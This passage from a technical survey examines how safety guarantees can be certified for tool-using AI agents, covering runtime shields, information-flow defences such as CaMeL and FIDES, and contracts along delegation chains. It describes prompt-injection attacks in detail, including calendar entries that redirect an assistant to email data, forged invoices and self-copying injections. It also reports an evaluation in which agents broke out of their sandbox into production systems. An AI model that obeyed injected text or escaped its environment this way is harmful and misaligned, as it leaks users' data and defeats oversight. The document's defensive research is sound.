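- Engineers know every possible outcome of a call, though not how likely each one is.

A statistical test on the logs can refute the first assumption but never prove it. When Baheri and Wei left out the fact about confirmation, the test detected a problem in 4 of 7 combinations. The assumption about stopping is also doubtful for the office assistant, because if it halts after booking a hotel but before booking the train, the company may have to pay for an unused room.

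On a small grid with known probabilities, the certificate bounded the risk at 7.2 percent, and the true worst case was 0.9 percent. In 100 repetitions with fresh data at each of two sample sizes, the true risk never exceeded the certified bound.

Baheri and Wei also simulated a file system in which the agent had to obtain confirmation before changing a production file. They built the shield from logs of 4,000 tasks in which a scripted agent did no harm. A simpler method, which treated the estimated probabilities as exact, certified zero risk because the logs contained no harm, but an adversarial agent then caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's shield treats an action that never occurred in a given state as maximally uncertain and blocks it if it could lead to harm. It prevented the harm while forbidding only 4.2 percent of the combinations of state and action.

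Seven agents, six of them language models, then ran 150 tasks each behind this shield. In about a quarter of the tasks, a file contained an injected instruction to delete the production logs and email them to someone. Without the shield, the share of tasks that ended unsafely ranged from 0 to 84.7 percent across agents. With it, none of the 1,050 tasks did. The largest model obeyed the injected instruction in 31 of 39 cases without the shield. The shield blocked the deletions, and the model still completed 55.3 percent of its tasks, the same share as before. A smaller model's completion rate rose from 3.3 to 38.7 percent because, after a block, it asked for the confirmation it had skipped.

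The models' small size matters little because the bound covers every controller. The environment's small size is a greater limitation, since it had only 96 combinations of state and action. Baheri and Wei also knew in advance what each tool could do.

### A newly connected tool

A new tool adds actions with no logs. The shield assumes the worst about them, so it blocks the tool wherever a possible outcome could lead to harm. If the assistant discovers the travel agent during a job, the shield blocks "hand over the booking" because the trip could exceed the budget. This is safe, but the assistant cannot use the agent until somebody has logged many bookings with it.

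The caution works only if engineers have listed the tool's possible outcomes. If they do not know that the travel agent can accept cancellation fees, the calculation omits that outcome and the bound may be wrong. A new tool can also change what existing actions do. After someone connects a service that forwards calendar changes to outside guests, a previously harmless calendar entry can disclose information. Baheri and Wei therefore limit their certificate to cases where the environment, interface, permissions, choice of facts and definition of harm stay unchanged.

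For the same reason, replacing a model has different effects on the two sides of a connection. The company can replace the assistant's language model without recalculating anything, because the bound covers every controller. But the travel agent is part of the environment, so if its operator replaces its model, the probabilities in the logs may no longer apply.

Calibrated judges need less knowledge of a new tool, and may perform as well on it as on the tools used for calibration. Rahman and colleagues calibrated on three of AgentDojo's four sets of tools and tested on the fourth. The error rate was at most 1.5 percent across all 24 combinations of model and tool set, within the 2 percent limit. They call this an empirical result, not a certificate, because the new fields need not resemble the old ones. Their bound for new fields adds the total variation distance to the limit. This distance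 is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. A distance of 0.1 would raise the limit from 2 to 12 percent, and the distance is unknown for a tool that nobody has seen before.

The method also reduced the share of tasks completed across the main tests, from 35.1 percent to 9.9 percent when the software rejected suspicious calls, and to 25.2 percent when it could restore trusted values.

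### Test results as runtime evidence

Perhaps engineers could avoid the need to judge behaviour at runtime by testing the assistant beforehand and making the tested configuration a condition of the certificate, as suggested above for the travel agent. The system would then only need to check that its current configuration matches the tested one. Conventional engineering works similarly, in that a baler's software does not repeat the brake tests in the field.

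This is sound if the running configuration is the tested one, the test tasks resemble the real ones, and there are enough of them to support the claimed rate. The number of tasks needed is the easiest of these to calculate. If an agent respects the spending limit in all 3,000 independent test tasks, we can be 95 percent confident that it breaks the limit in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such tasks. At 200 bookings a day, that could still mean a violation every five days. Each task counts as one test however many steps it has, because each step depends on the ones before it, as *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out.

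The tested configuration has to include the host, often called the scaffold in research on agents. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) criticises inferring how an agent will act from questions put to its language model alone. An agent's model receives longer and more complex inputs than a questionnaire. Rigorous bounds for a model alone are similarly limited. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability of harmful output for one fixed prompt, but an agent's prompt changes with every tool result.

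The evidence on how much the host matters is mixed. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that changing the host can change an evaluation's conclusions, as well as which tasks a model solves, even when the model's overall score does not improve. In *DCAS* (2026), every fine-tuned model did worse with at least one host it had not been trained on. By contrast, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model's abilities carried over well across eight configurations from six families of hosts. These results all concern ability, and a model that writes equally good code in two hosts might still stay within a spending limit in only one of them. It therefore seems safer to treat a new host as a new configuration.

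Test results are much better evidence about accidents than about attacks, because attackers do not draw their inputs from the test set. In Jawad and colleagues' experiments, a judge whose instructions came from a standard optimiser missed 37 percent of single attacks, but 80 percent when the attacker could try 40 variants of each.

Researchers on embedded systems have a way to use test results when conditions vary. *CUBICS* (2026) divides the operating conditions of a machine-learning component into situations and gives the component a separate safety contract for each. During operation, software updates its estimates of the current situation and of the component's safety. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) similarly updates confidence in a safety argument as evidence comes in. A certificate for the travel agent could treat ordinary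 train bookings and group bookings as separate situations, each with its own tests and a guarantee that ends when too many of those bookings go wrong. One company's assistant would handle too few bookings to detect this in time, so the operator would have to collect results from all its clients, and the clients would need a reason to trust those results.

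## When data carries instructions

Safety guarantees build on the interface contract, a more ordinary agreement between software components. A component's developer promises that it will behave in a stated way if the caller supplies inputs of a stated form. For the tractor's speed control, the input might be a target speed between 0 and 15 km/h, and the developer might promise that the tractor will get within 0.5 km/h of that speed in five seconds. The baler's engineers can rely on this without knowing how the tractor's software works.

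The contract rests on the premise that well-formed data can change a component's result but not its purpose. Engineers rarely write this down because it is obviously true of most software. A target of 12 km/h instead of 8 makes the tractor go faster, but no number in the permitted range makes it switch on the power take-off or send the farmer's field maps to somebody. Engineers can therefore test a few values, such as both ends of the range, and infer what happens in between, which they cannot do with a language model.

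### A calendar entry that redirects the assistant

To plan the supplier visit, the office assistant requests the next two weeks' entries from the calendar server. Under the server's contract, each entry has a title, a start time, an end time and a description of up to 1,000 characters. Suppose somebody outside the company has sent the employee an invitation, which the calendar added automatically. The description contains a request for any assistant that reads it to email the rest of the calendar to a certain address. The times are valid and the description is short enough, so the entry passes the host's checks and the host adds it to the model's input. The model may then output a call to the email tool with the calendar as the message.

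This is prompt injection, in which a language model treats text in data as an instruction. Willison (2025) says in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types part of a database command into a form and a badly written program executes it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the employee's request and the calendar entry as one sequence of text.

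Every component kept its contract. The calendar server returned the entry as stored, the model produced a valid call, and the email tool delivered the message to the address it was given. Model Context Protocol describes how researchers demonstrated this kind of attack with a malicious Google Calendar entry, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer.

### Why schemas and labels do not restore the contract

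A schema could prevent the attack only by banning free text. A date or a choice from a short list cannot contain an instruction, although an attacker can still supply the wrong date. But people need to write freely in the description field, and any instruction in English is also a valid description. Blocking certain words would not help much, since a genuine entry may well contain "please forward this to Anna". The host would need a judge to interpret whether that sentence is meant for the employee or the assistant, and the judge would sometimes be wrong.

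A truthful read-only label is no better, because the text the lookup returns can still change what the model does with the email tool. The closed-world label is even misleading here, since strangers can add text to the company's calendar by sending invitations. According to Model Context Protocol, a label in a tool's definition cannot make a model ignore malicious instructions.

Tool descriptions can also carry instructions. The host puts them into the model's prompt, so a sentence in one can influence the model even if it never calls that tool. The same applies to agent cards if the host has a model choose between travel agents by reading the skills listed in their cards. An operator could write in its card that all other travel agents are unavailable, or that requests must include the employee's passport number. A signature would prove who wrote the sentence but wouldn't stop the model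 from reading it.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's lethal trifecta is what allows an injected instruction to lead to data theft. If P stands for access to private data, U for exposure to untrusted content and E for a way to send data out, the condition is

P AND U AND E,

evaluated over all the tools in the session together.

| Part of the supplier visit | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
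| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar server | Yes | Yes, in invitations | No |
| Email tool | Yes, in the inbox | Yes, in incoming messages | Yes |
| Travel agent | No | Yes, in its replies | Yes, in the task it receives |

The email tool satisfies the condition by itself. GitHub's official MCP server also satisfied it in an attack that Willison describes, because the server could read public reports that anybody can file, read private code, and publish changes. The ways data can leave a system are easy to overlook, since a tool that only loads an image from a web address can transmit data as part of the address.

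Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, and Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the combination. But arranging the supplier visit requires all three, because the assistant must know when the employee is free, read the supplier's reply and answer it.

The trifecta also covers only data theft. Untrusted content and a payment tool are enough for an unwanted payment, so a session without private data can still cost the company money.

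### What fails in a ConSert

A ConSert permits a guarantee g whenever its function f yields 1. To justify this, the engineers have to show that, for every well-formed input d,

f(x₁, …, xₖ) = 1 implies that the component's behaviour on d satisfies g.

For the tractor, d is a speed command, and the engineers know how the tractor responds across the whole range. For the assistant, d is everything the model has read in the session, and the guarantee depends on the content of all that text. Some well-formed texts make the model violate g, so the implication is false even if the engineers chose f carefully and every check in it works.

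The engineers could add to f the missing condition that nothing the model has read contains an instruction that would make it violate g. No partner could meet this condition if it were a demand. The calendar server's developer can guarantee that the server returns entries unaltered, but outsiders without certificates write some of them. Checking the condition as runtime evidence would again require a judge.

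ConSerts also depend on the assumption that a guarantee lapses only when one of its inputs changes to 0. If the employee connects a news server in the middle of the job, all the inputs stay at 1, because the email server is still the approved version and the calendar password is still read-only. But the model now reads text from many more strangers, and the guarantee "no confidential entry leaves the company" may no longer be true.

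### How often models follow injected instructions

How much this matters depends on how often models follow such instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants wrote text for an email, a file or a web page that an agent would read during its task. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In one of these scenarios, the agent had to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

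All 13 models were vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike most real attackers, participants could see the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. They did not study attackers who adapt to the agent's replies over several turns.

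Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, built a benchmark from the attacks. In September 2026, Anthropic published benchmark results for models that had not been targets in the competitions. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 1.0 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. It was 9.2 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24 and 53 percent for most of the others.

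These attacks are fixed, and an attacker who can adapt does much better. Anthropic also used an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained and then ran on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The table compares the two tests for three models, all with extended thinking.

| Model | Fixed attacks: success within 15 attempts | Adaptive attacker: successful attempts | Adaptive attacker, with injection detectors |
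| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Opus 5 | 4.8% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Fable 5 | 6.5% | 86.9% | 34.1% |

Anthropic calls the adaptive test highly permissive and does not expect such rates in practice. But even with the detectors, the attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

All the successful attacks against Fable 5.1 came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's software passes a request to that model when it triggers a filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests, and none led to a successful attack. The flagged requests may have differed in other ways, but a safeguard against one hazard seems to have increased another. A certificate for "an agent running Fable 5.1" would have to cover the older model as well.

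Results also change with the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, although OpenAI had conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. In a later Anthropic test of 110 browser scenarios, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 7 with the safeguards off and in none with them on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but the model refused openly malicious requests less often than the other models tested.

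On the fixed attacks, a single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1 percent of the time. If somebody sent a malicious invitation to 1,000 employees and the outcomes were independent, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent. But the employees' assistants may all run the same model and read the same invitation, so an attack that works on one could work on most of them. This common cause is a reason not to treat the average rate like a sensor's failure rate.

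### Planning before reading

Other defences limit the consequences if a model is deceived. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contrasts heuristics, such as marking untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, with architectures that keep such text away from the component that plans tool calls.

Willison proposed such an architecture with two models in 2023. The privileged model can call tools but reads only the user's request, and the quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. If the quarantined model summarises an email, the host stores the summary under a name such as `summary_1`. The privileged model can then request "show `summary_1` to the user" without reading the summary.

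*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a gap that researchers at Google DeepMind found in this design. Suppose the user wants to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, but an instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The document then goes to the wrong person even though the plan has not changed.

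DeepMind's system, CaMeL, closes the gap by also tracking where each value came from. For part of the supplier visit, it would work roughly as follows.

1. The privileged model turns the employee's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. It has not read any emails or calendar entries at this point.
2. An interpreter runs the program line by line. When a line needs something from untrusted text, such as the day that the supplier prefers, the quarantined model extracts it in a fixed format, here a date.
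3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their tags.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a policy, such as "send emails without asking only to trusted addresses".

The malicious calendar entry can no longer add an email to the plan, because the plan was finished before any model read the entry. It might still make the quarantined model return the wrong free day. Data can therefore change the result of the planned steps but not their purpose, as the interface contract requires. However, somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date.

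### Labels that follow the data

A fixed program is awkward when the next step depends on what the assistant finds. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the model plan as it goes. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, such as a list of people who may read it. When the software combines data, the result is trusted only if every part is, and only people on all the lists may read it. If the employee and the manager may read a calendar entry, and the employee and the supplier may read a price quote, an email based on both may go only to the employee.

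These rules also apply to the model's context, meaning everything it has read so far. A single untrusted email would make the whole context untrusted, and the policy would block every consequential call. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables and showing the model only the variables' names. If the planning model needs to know whether the supplier has accepted Tuesday, a quarantined model can read the email and answer yes or no. A policy can let the planning model see this answer because a yes or no is unlikely to contain an instruction, although an attacker could still turn a no into a yes.

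The assistant has to reveal some information to do its job. For example, the supplier learns that the employee is free on Tuesday. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* therefore compares what an attacker can learn through an injection with what the task would have revealed anyway.

Label tracking is easy to get slightly wrong. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL marks a variable as secret only if the program actually changes it in a branch that depends on a secret. If the program skips the branch, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value also reveals something about the secret. A program could use this to disclose whether a bank balance is above a certain amount. The planning model does not read the attacker's text, so it is unlikely to write such a program, but a proof of security cannot assume that it won't.

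Garby and colleagues designed a programming language in which every operation passes on the labels, and they used Lean to prove that the language has a property called noninterference. This means, roughly, that changing the secret data cannot change the probabilities of the public results, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The proof covers every program in the language, including those a language model writes during the job.

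Labels also have to outlast a single request. An assistant might save notes on the supplier's email today and use them for a payment next week. *SPA* (2026) stores the labels with the saved data, so the notes remain untrusted when the assistant uses them.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with the model GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent. With the checks, none succeeded against either the basic agent or FIDES. The checks also stopped much legitimate work. The basic agent completed 98.8 percent of the banking tasks without them and 37.5 percent with them. FIDES completed 52.5 percent with the checks on, so hiding untrusted text recovered part of the loss. A better model seems to help, since FIDES's average lead over the basic agent across all tasks grew from 8 percent to 16 percent when the reasoning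 model o1 replaced GPT-4o.

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with newer models. They compared it with Randori, an agent that they had built in their own language and whose checks are always on.

| System and model | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on | Successful attacks, checks on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
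| Randori, GPT-5.2 | – | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | – | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

The completion rates come from 16 tasks, each run three times without an attack, and the margins of error are about plus or minus 19 to 27 percentage points. The comparison also comes from the developers of a competing system. But completion rates were much lower with CaMeL's checks on, and this was true for both models.

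With the checks off, 5 of 622 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. Turning the checks on stopped those 5 but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. Planning before reading stopped nearly all the attacks without the checks, partly because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack requires a tool call that the plan would never contain. However, the attacks come from AgentDojo, which is older than CaMeL, so they do not target this design. Attackers who knew about the plan would concentrate on the values that pass through it.

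Randori loses fewer tasks because its plan can contain endorsements. An endorsement, which the model writes before reading any outside data, lets the agent use a particular untrusted value for a sensitive action, such as paying the amount on an invoice. Without endorsements, Randori's completion rate with a third model, Qwen3.7-plus, fell from 75.0 to 62.5 percent. An endorsement weakens the protection against manipulation, but Garby and colleagues proved that it does not weaken the protection of secrets.

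Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task. The user told the agent to read a file and pay whatever it specified, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The endorsement allowed the agent to use the file, and the labels could not show that the request in it was false. Garby and colleagues attribute such cases to a general limit of information-flow defences, since the developers of other systems report similar ones. A forged hotel invoice could have the same effect in the supplier visit.

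### Tools that arrive after the plan

Costa and colleagues assume that attackers cannot influence the tool descriptions, which is reasonable if a company has approved every tool. But if the assistant finds the travel agent during the job, the planning model needs a description of what the travel agent does. Using the operator's description would bring untrusted text into the part of the system that is supposed to be isolated. *SPA* fixes the complete plan before any tool runs, so adding the travel agent partway through would require a new plan.

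The host could have the quarantined model translate the description into an entry from a shared list of skills and show the planning model only that entry. The operator could still misrepresent its service but could not give the planning model instructions. This would work only for skills already defined, so it depends on the shared vocabularies discussed earlier.

With these restrictions, an assessor could certify a weaker guarantee than the one that failed, for example that text from outside sources never decides which tools the host calls. The conditions might be that the planning model reads only approved descriptions and that every connected server labels its data correctly. The host can check the first condition exactly, since it is a fact about the composition. The second is a demand on the servers, and current MCP servers do not have to meet it.

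### A hazard analysis with required labels

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose making such labels compulsory. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts using tools for listing events, changing events and sending emails. A user adds a medical appointment that overlaps with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague, disclosing what the appointment is for. There is no attacker, so a detector for injected instructions would not catch this.

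Doshi and colleagues start with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, the method that Tetteh and colleagues automated. They list the people affected and what each values, such as privacy for the user and timely notice for the other participants. The opposite of each value is a loss. They derive requirements from the behaviour that could cause a loss, then turn those requirements into rules that software can check. One rule is that no email may contain data that is private to its recipient. Another is that the agent must email each participant once after every change to an event.

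The rules fall into four groups:

- The blocklist contains flows that the software always stops, such as private data going into an email.
- The mustlist contains required steps, such as the emails after a change.
- The allowlist contains steps that need no confirmation, such as the first email to each participant.
- The confirmation group contains cases that the user has to decide, such as whether an email may mention a private reason.

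A gate can enforce the blocklist directly, but for the mustlist it can only block other calls until the emails have gone out.

To apply the rules, the host needs more information than MCP's optional hints provide. Under the proposal, every server must label what its tools can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. A label can also be "unsure", which could trigger a question to the user. Responses would carry labels too, as in some proposals for extending MCP's annotations.

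Doshi and colleagues then modelled the agent, its tools and the labels in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Alloy's analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a set length for one that breaks a rule. Without the rules in force, the analyser quickly found a sequence in which private data reached an external email. With the rules in force, it found no violation, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the participants.

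The result guarantees that the rules are sufficient in the model, for these three tools and for sequences up to the chosen length. It does not cover errors in the software that would enforce the rules, or a medical appointment wrongly labelled as public. Doshi and colleagues have not run the design on a benchmark, so its effect on how many tasks agents complete is unknown. They accept that agents will lose some autonomy, and they recommend the method for agents with a narrow job, because precise requirements are hard to write for an agent that might do anything.

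Since the search is automatic, a host could in principle repeat it whenever a tool joins the session, as Rushby proposed checking an aircraft's configuration at load time. Doshi and colleagues have not built this, though they plan a program that intercepts real tool calls. The result would also be only as reliable as the new tool's labels. For an open market, they suggest restricting agents to trusted vendors or having the labels certified before a tool is connected. A travel agent the assistant finds during the job would qualify only if somebody had already certified its labels.

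## Guarantees along a chain of agents

Even if certified, the travel agent's labels would describe only the travel agent. The agent passes the payment to another company's service, which may in turn use other programs. A sequence in which each agent passes part of its task to the next is called a delegation chain. The employee deals only with the assistant at the start of the chain but needs a guarantee about the end, where the money moves.

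### The assume-guarantee rule

Engineers combine the guarantees of separate components with assume-guarantee reasoning. Write ⟨a⟩ M ⟨g⟩ for "component M ensures g whenever a holds". If A delegates to B, and B delegates to C, the rule is

⟨true⟩ C ⟨g_C⟩, ⟨g_C⟩ B ⟨g_B⟩, ⟨g_B⟩ A ⟨g_A⟩ ⊢ ⟨true⟩ A, B and C together ⟨g_A⟩,

where "true" means that there is no assumption. For the supplier visit, the contracts might be:

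- The payment service (C) never charges more for a task, in total, than the limit sent with that task.
- If the payment service does this, the travel agent (B) never spends more on a job than the client's limit.
- If the travel agent does this, the assistant (A) keeps the cost of the trip to 600 euros.

A ConSert follows the same logic, with its demands as the assumptions. The rule is sound, but the chain must meet four conditions for it to apply.

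Each party must meet its contract. The payment service may be conventional software that engineers can test thoroughly, but the travel agent's behaviour depends on a language model and whatever text it reads. A certificate like the one Tuan and Sanyal propose covers one version of one agent, so each company in the chain would need its own.

The guarantees must also satisfy the assumptions above them in the chain. Suppose the payment service guarantees that each payment, rather than the total, stays within the limit. The travel agent could then send the 600-euro limit twice and pay 210 euros for the train and 420 for the hotel. Both payments are within the limit, but the trip costs 630 euros.

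The contracts have to cover every way money can move. None of the three applies if the hotel charges a cancellation fee directly to the company's card, or if the travel agent switches to a payment service that has no such guarantee.

Finally, the assumptions must not be circular. The travel agent's developers might assume that the payment service rejects duplicate payments, while the payment service's developers assume that its clients never send any. Each contract is correct given the other, but neither system is required to prevent duplicates, so the company may pay twice.

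An assessor could check all of this for a fixed chain. When the chain forms during the job, the assistant's host has access to its own contract and perhaps the travel agent's, but not to those further along the chain.

### Authority, origin and behaviour

Several different things can pass along a chain, and it is easy to take one of them for another.

| What passes along | Direction | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
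| Authority | From the employee towards the payment service | "You may spend up to 340 euros on a hotel" |
| Information about origin | Both ways | "The employee asked for this trip"; "this account number comes from the hotel's invoice" |
| Behavioural guarantee | From the payment service towards the employee | "Every payment arrives before the reservation lapses" |

Most security proposals for chains focus on authority. They require each agent to pass on no more authority than it received, so that the sets of permitted actions satisfy U_C ⊆ U_B ⊆ U_A. The employee might authorise 600 euros for the trip, the assistant 550 for travel and the travel agent 340 for one hotel. This limits losses, because an attacker who took over the payment service could then spend at most 340 euros.

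However, narrowing each agent's authority does not limit what several agents can spend together. The travel agent could give two payment services authority to spend 550 euros each. Neither would have more authority than the travel agent received, but together they could spend 1,100 euros. To enforce the budget, the travel agent has to divide it between them, or a single party has to keep a running total.

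Limiting an agent's authority also does not establish where a request came from. If an injected instruction replaces the hotel's account number with an attacker's, paying the attacker 340 euros is still within the limit. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) points out that A2A identifies the caller on each connection but does not pass that identity on, so each agent can identify only its immediate caller. The payment service receives the travel agent's request without the employee's name or the request's history. Existing login standards can record a signed chain of delegations and prevent one agent from reusing another's credentials. But agent protocols make these features optional, so no agent can assume that its partners use them.

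Behavioural guarantees have to pass up the chain, so passing authority down it cannot deliver them. The assistant may give the travel agent permission to spend 550 euros without learning whether it will book the right night or what it does with the employee's passport number. An agent can also act outside its authority. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation in which agents were supposed to solve a security benchmark. They broke out of their isolated environment through an unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AGNTCY cites this as a reason to tie authority to single tasks, but nobody had authorised the break-out.

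Actions that are each permitted can add up to a violation. Lotfi and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates capacity in a mobile network and gradually reduces the emergency services' share. Each reduction passes its check, but together they make the network miss the required recovery time.

### Five agents and two checkers

Suppose that a chain has five agents and that each meets its guarantee in 99 percent of tasks. If fᵢ is the failure probability of agent i, then

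P(all five succeed) ≥ 1 − (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄ + f₅) = 1 − 5 × 0.01 = 0.95.

This holds whether the agents' failures are independent or linked, for example by a shared language model, because the probability that at least one agent fails can never exceed the sum of their separate failure probabilities.

If two checkers examine the same action and each misses 1 percent of violations, a violation gets through only when both miss it. How often that happens depends almost entirely on what the checkers have in common.

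| | Failures never coincide | Failures are independent | Failures always coincide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five agents: all succeed | 95% | 95.1% | 99% |
| Two checkers: both miss | 0% | 0.01% | 1% |

A shared weakness therefore does not worsen the figure for the chain, but it makes the second checker useless. Even partial overlap lets many more violations through. Suppose both checkers always miss a type of violation that makes up 0.2 percent of cases, and miss the rest independently. Each still misses 1 percent overall, but together they miss about 0.21 percent, about 20 times as many as if they were fully independent. Two checkers built on similar language models may well overlap in this way, and the dependency lists that ConSerts use would not reveal it if the models had different names.

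The guarantee weakens as the chain gets longer. With 20 agents of the same quality, the lower bound is 80 percent, and with 100 it is zero. Calculating the bound requires knowing how many agents are in the chain.

All these figures are averages over some mix of tasks, and an attacker does not pick tasks at random. Suppose the travel agent exceeds its limit in 1 percent of test tasks because it misreads a certain phrase in hotel offers. A dishonest hotel that discovers the phrase can put it in every offer, and the failure rate for that hotel's guests may approach 100 percent. The inequality above still holds, but the 1 percent measured in testing is no longer the right failure rate to use in it, and the right rate is unknown.

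The same happens to the two checkers, even if they miss ordinary violations independently. An attacker with copies of both can test variants of a text in private. At a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the attacker can expect about one success in 10,000 attempts and can then reuse that text. One text may also affect several agents. "Prompt Infection" describes an attack in which an injected instruction copies itself from agent to agent, even if the agents do not share all their messages.

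### Three layers with linked guarantees

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a position paper from May 2026, applies this reasoning to the stages of a single agent's work. Each contract holds with a certain probability, and each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. The example is a care robot told to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods.

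1. The user layer checks the robot's plan before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan that enters a room during a rest period, and it passes limits such as a maximum speed to the later layers.
2. The operational layer compares the plan with the actual situation. Room 15 is closed for a medical procedure, so the layer removes that visit. The corridor to room 12 is dim, so it lowers the speed limit.
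3. The functional layer controls the movements themselves. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor. If furniture blocks the way in room 18, it reports this to the layers above, which revise the plan.

The argument for three layers is that the information needed for each check becomes available at a different time. Checking the plan cannot establish that a room is free, because that has to be observed later, and no observation before the start can establish that the arm will not press too hard. A system with fewer layers must therefore leave something unchecked or contain the missing layer where an assessor cannot see it. This argument seems convincing for robots but applies only loosely to the office assistant, since a booking has no continuous movement to control, although the price can still change between the plan and the payment.

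If three layers succeed with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, adding their failure probabilities gives a lower bound of 0.77 on the probability that all three succeed. If bad sensors reduce the operational layer's probability from 0.90 to 0.75, the bound drops to 0.62, and raising both other layers to 0.99 increases it only to 0.73. Most of the effort should therefore go to the weakest layer.

The paper acknowledges that its numbers are illustrative, but some are also inconsistent. Two formulas that should both give the exact probability yield 0.826 and 0.857 because their inputs contradict each other. Another formula adds the probabilities that two layers fail together. The paper presents the result, 0.830, as a better lower bound, but it exceeds one of the exact values. The formula gives an upper bound because it omits the correction for all three layers failing at once. When only the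 separate probabilities are known, the simple sum is the formula to use.

Measuring those probabilities is difficult too, because an agent's steps are not independent trials and engineers have to repeat the measurements whenever the language model changes. The contracts are also brittle, because a guarantee lapses completely if its assumption fails even slightly. The paper suggests guarantees that weaken in proportion to the violation. These would need a measure of how much two behaviours differ, which engineers have for speeds and distances but not for the meaning of a plan written in words.

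The architecture's most serious limitation for the supplier visit is that it covers only one agent. Its first layer checks whether a plan matches what a human asked for, but nothing checks the messages that agents send each other. The paper proposes another layer that would trace every incoming instruction back to a verified person, and describes this as the most important extension once the single-agent problems are solved.

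### From a signed grant to a single-use permit

Zheng and Yang (2026), of the security firm ZAST.AI, have built something close to that extra layer in *CONTINUITY*. They start from the observation that good security controls can fail in combination because a fact that one control relied on is lost before it reaches the next.

In the paper's example, a policy check approves a payment of 5,000 to "merchant 9". A program called an adapter then replaces this alias with a bank account number. An attacker who has taken over the adapter can insert their own account number and sign the result. The signature is genuine, the operation is still a payment, and a permit issued after this step matches the attacker's payment exactly. But there is no evidence that the account belongs to merchant 9.

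CONTINUITY therefore gives each component a contract

Cᵢ = (Aᵢ, Gᵢ, Pᵢ, Mᵢ),

with assumptions Aᵢ about the input, guarantees Gᵢ about the output, fields Pᵢ that the component must leave alone, and permitted changes Mᵢ. A payment passes through the following steps.

1. A trusted authority signs a root grant. It names the user, the agent, the task and the permitted tools, sets limits for individual values, and has an expiry date.
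2. Each component signs a receipt for what it received and what it passed on.
3. If a component changes a protected field, it needs a statement from an independent party. For the alias, a trusted directory signs the link between "merchant 9" and the account number.
4. A verifier works out the changes for itself, checks every receipt, and issues a permit for exactly one action.
5. Immediately before the money moves, the software that carries out the payment checks the permit again, including whether somebody has revoked the grant or already used the permit.

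Authority can grow along the chain only through another signed grant, so a language model cannot create it by summarising or rewording. Data from outside needs a signed release. If the amount comes from an emailed invoice, for example, the release covers that exact amount from that invoice, for that payment, within a set range. Authority and information about origin are passed along together. Zheng and Yang prove that if all these conditions hold and every payment route ends in such a check, each payment has a complete record leading back to the grant, even if an attacker controls the language model.

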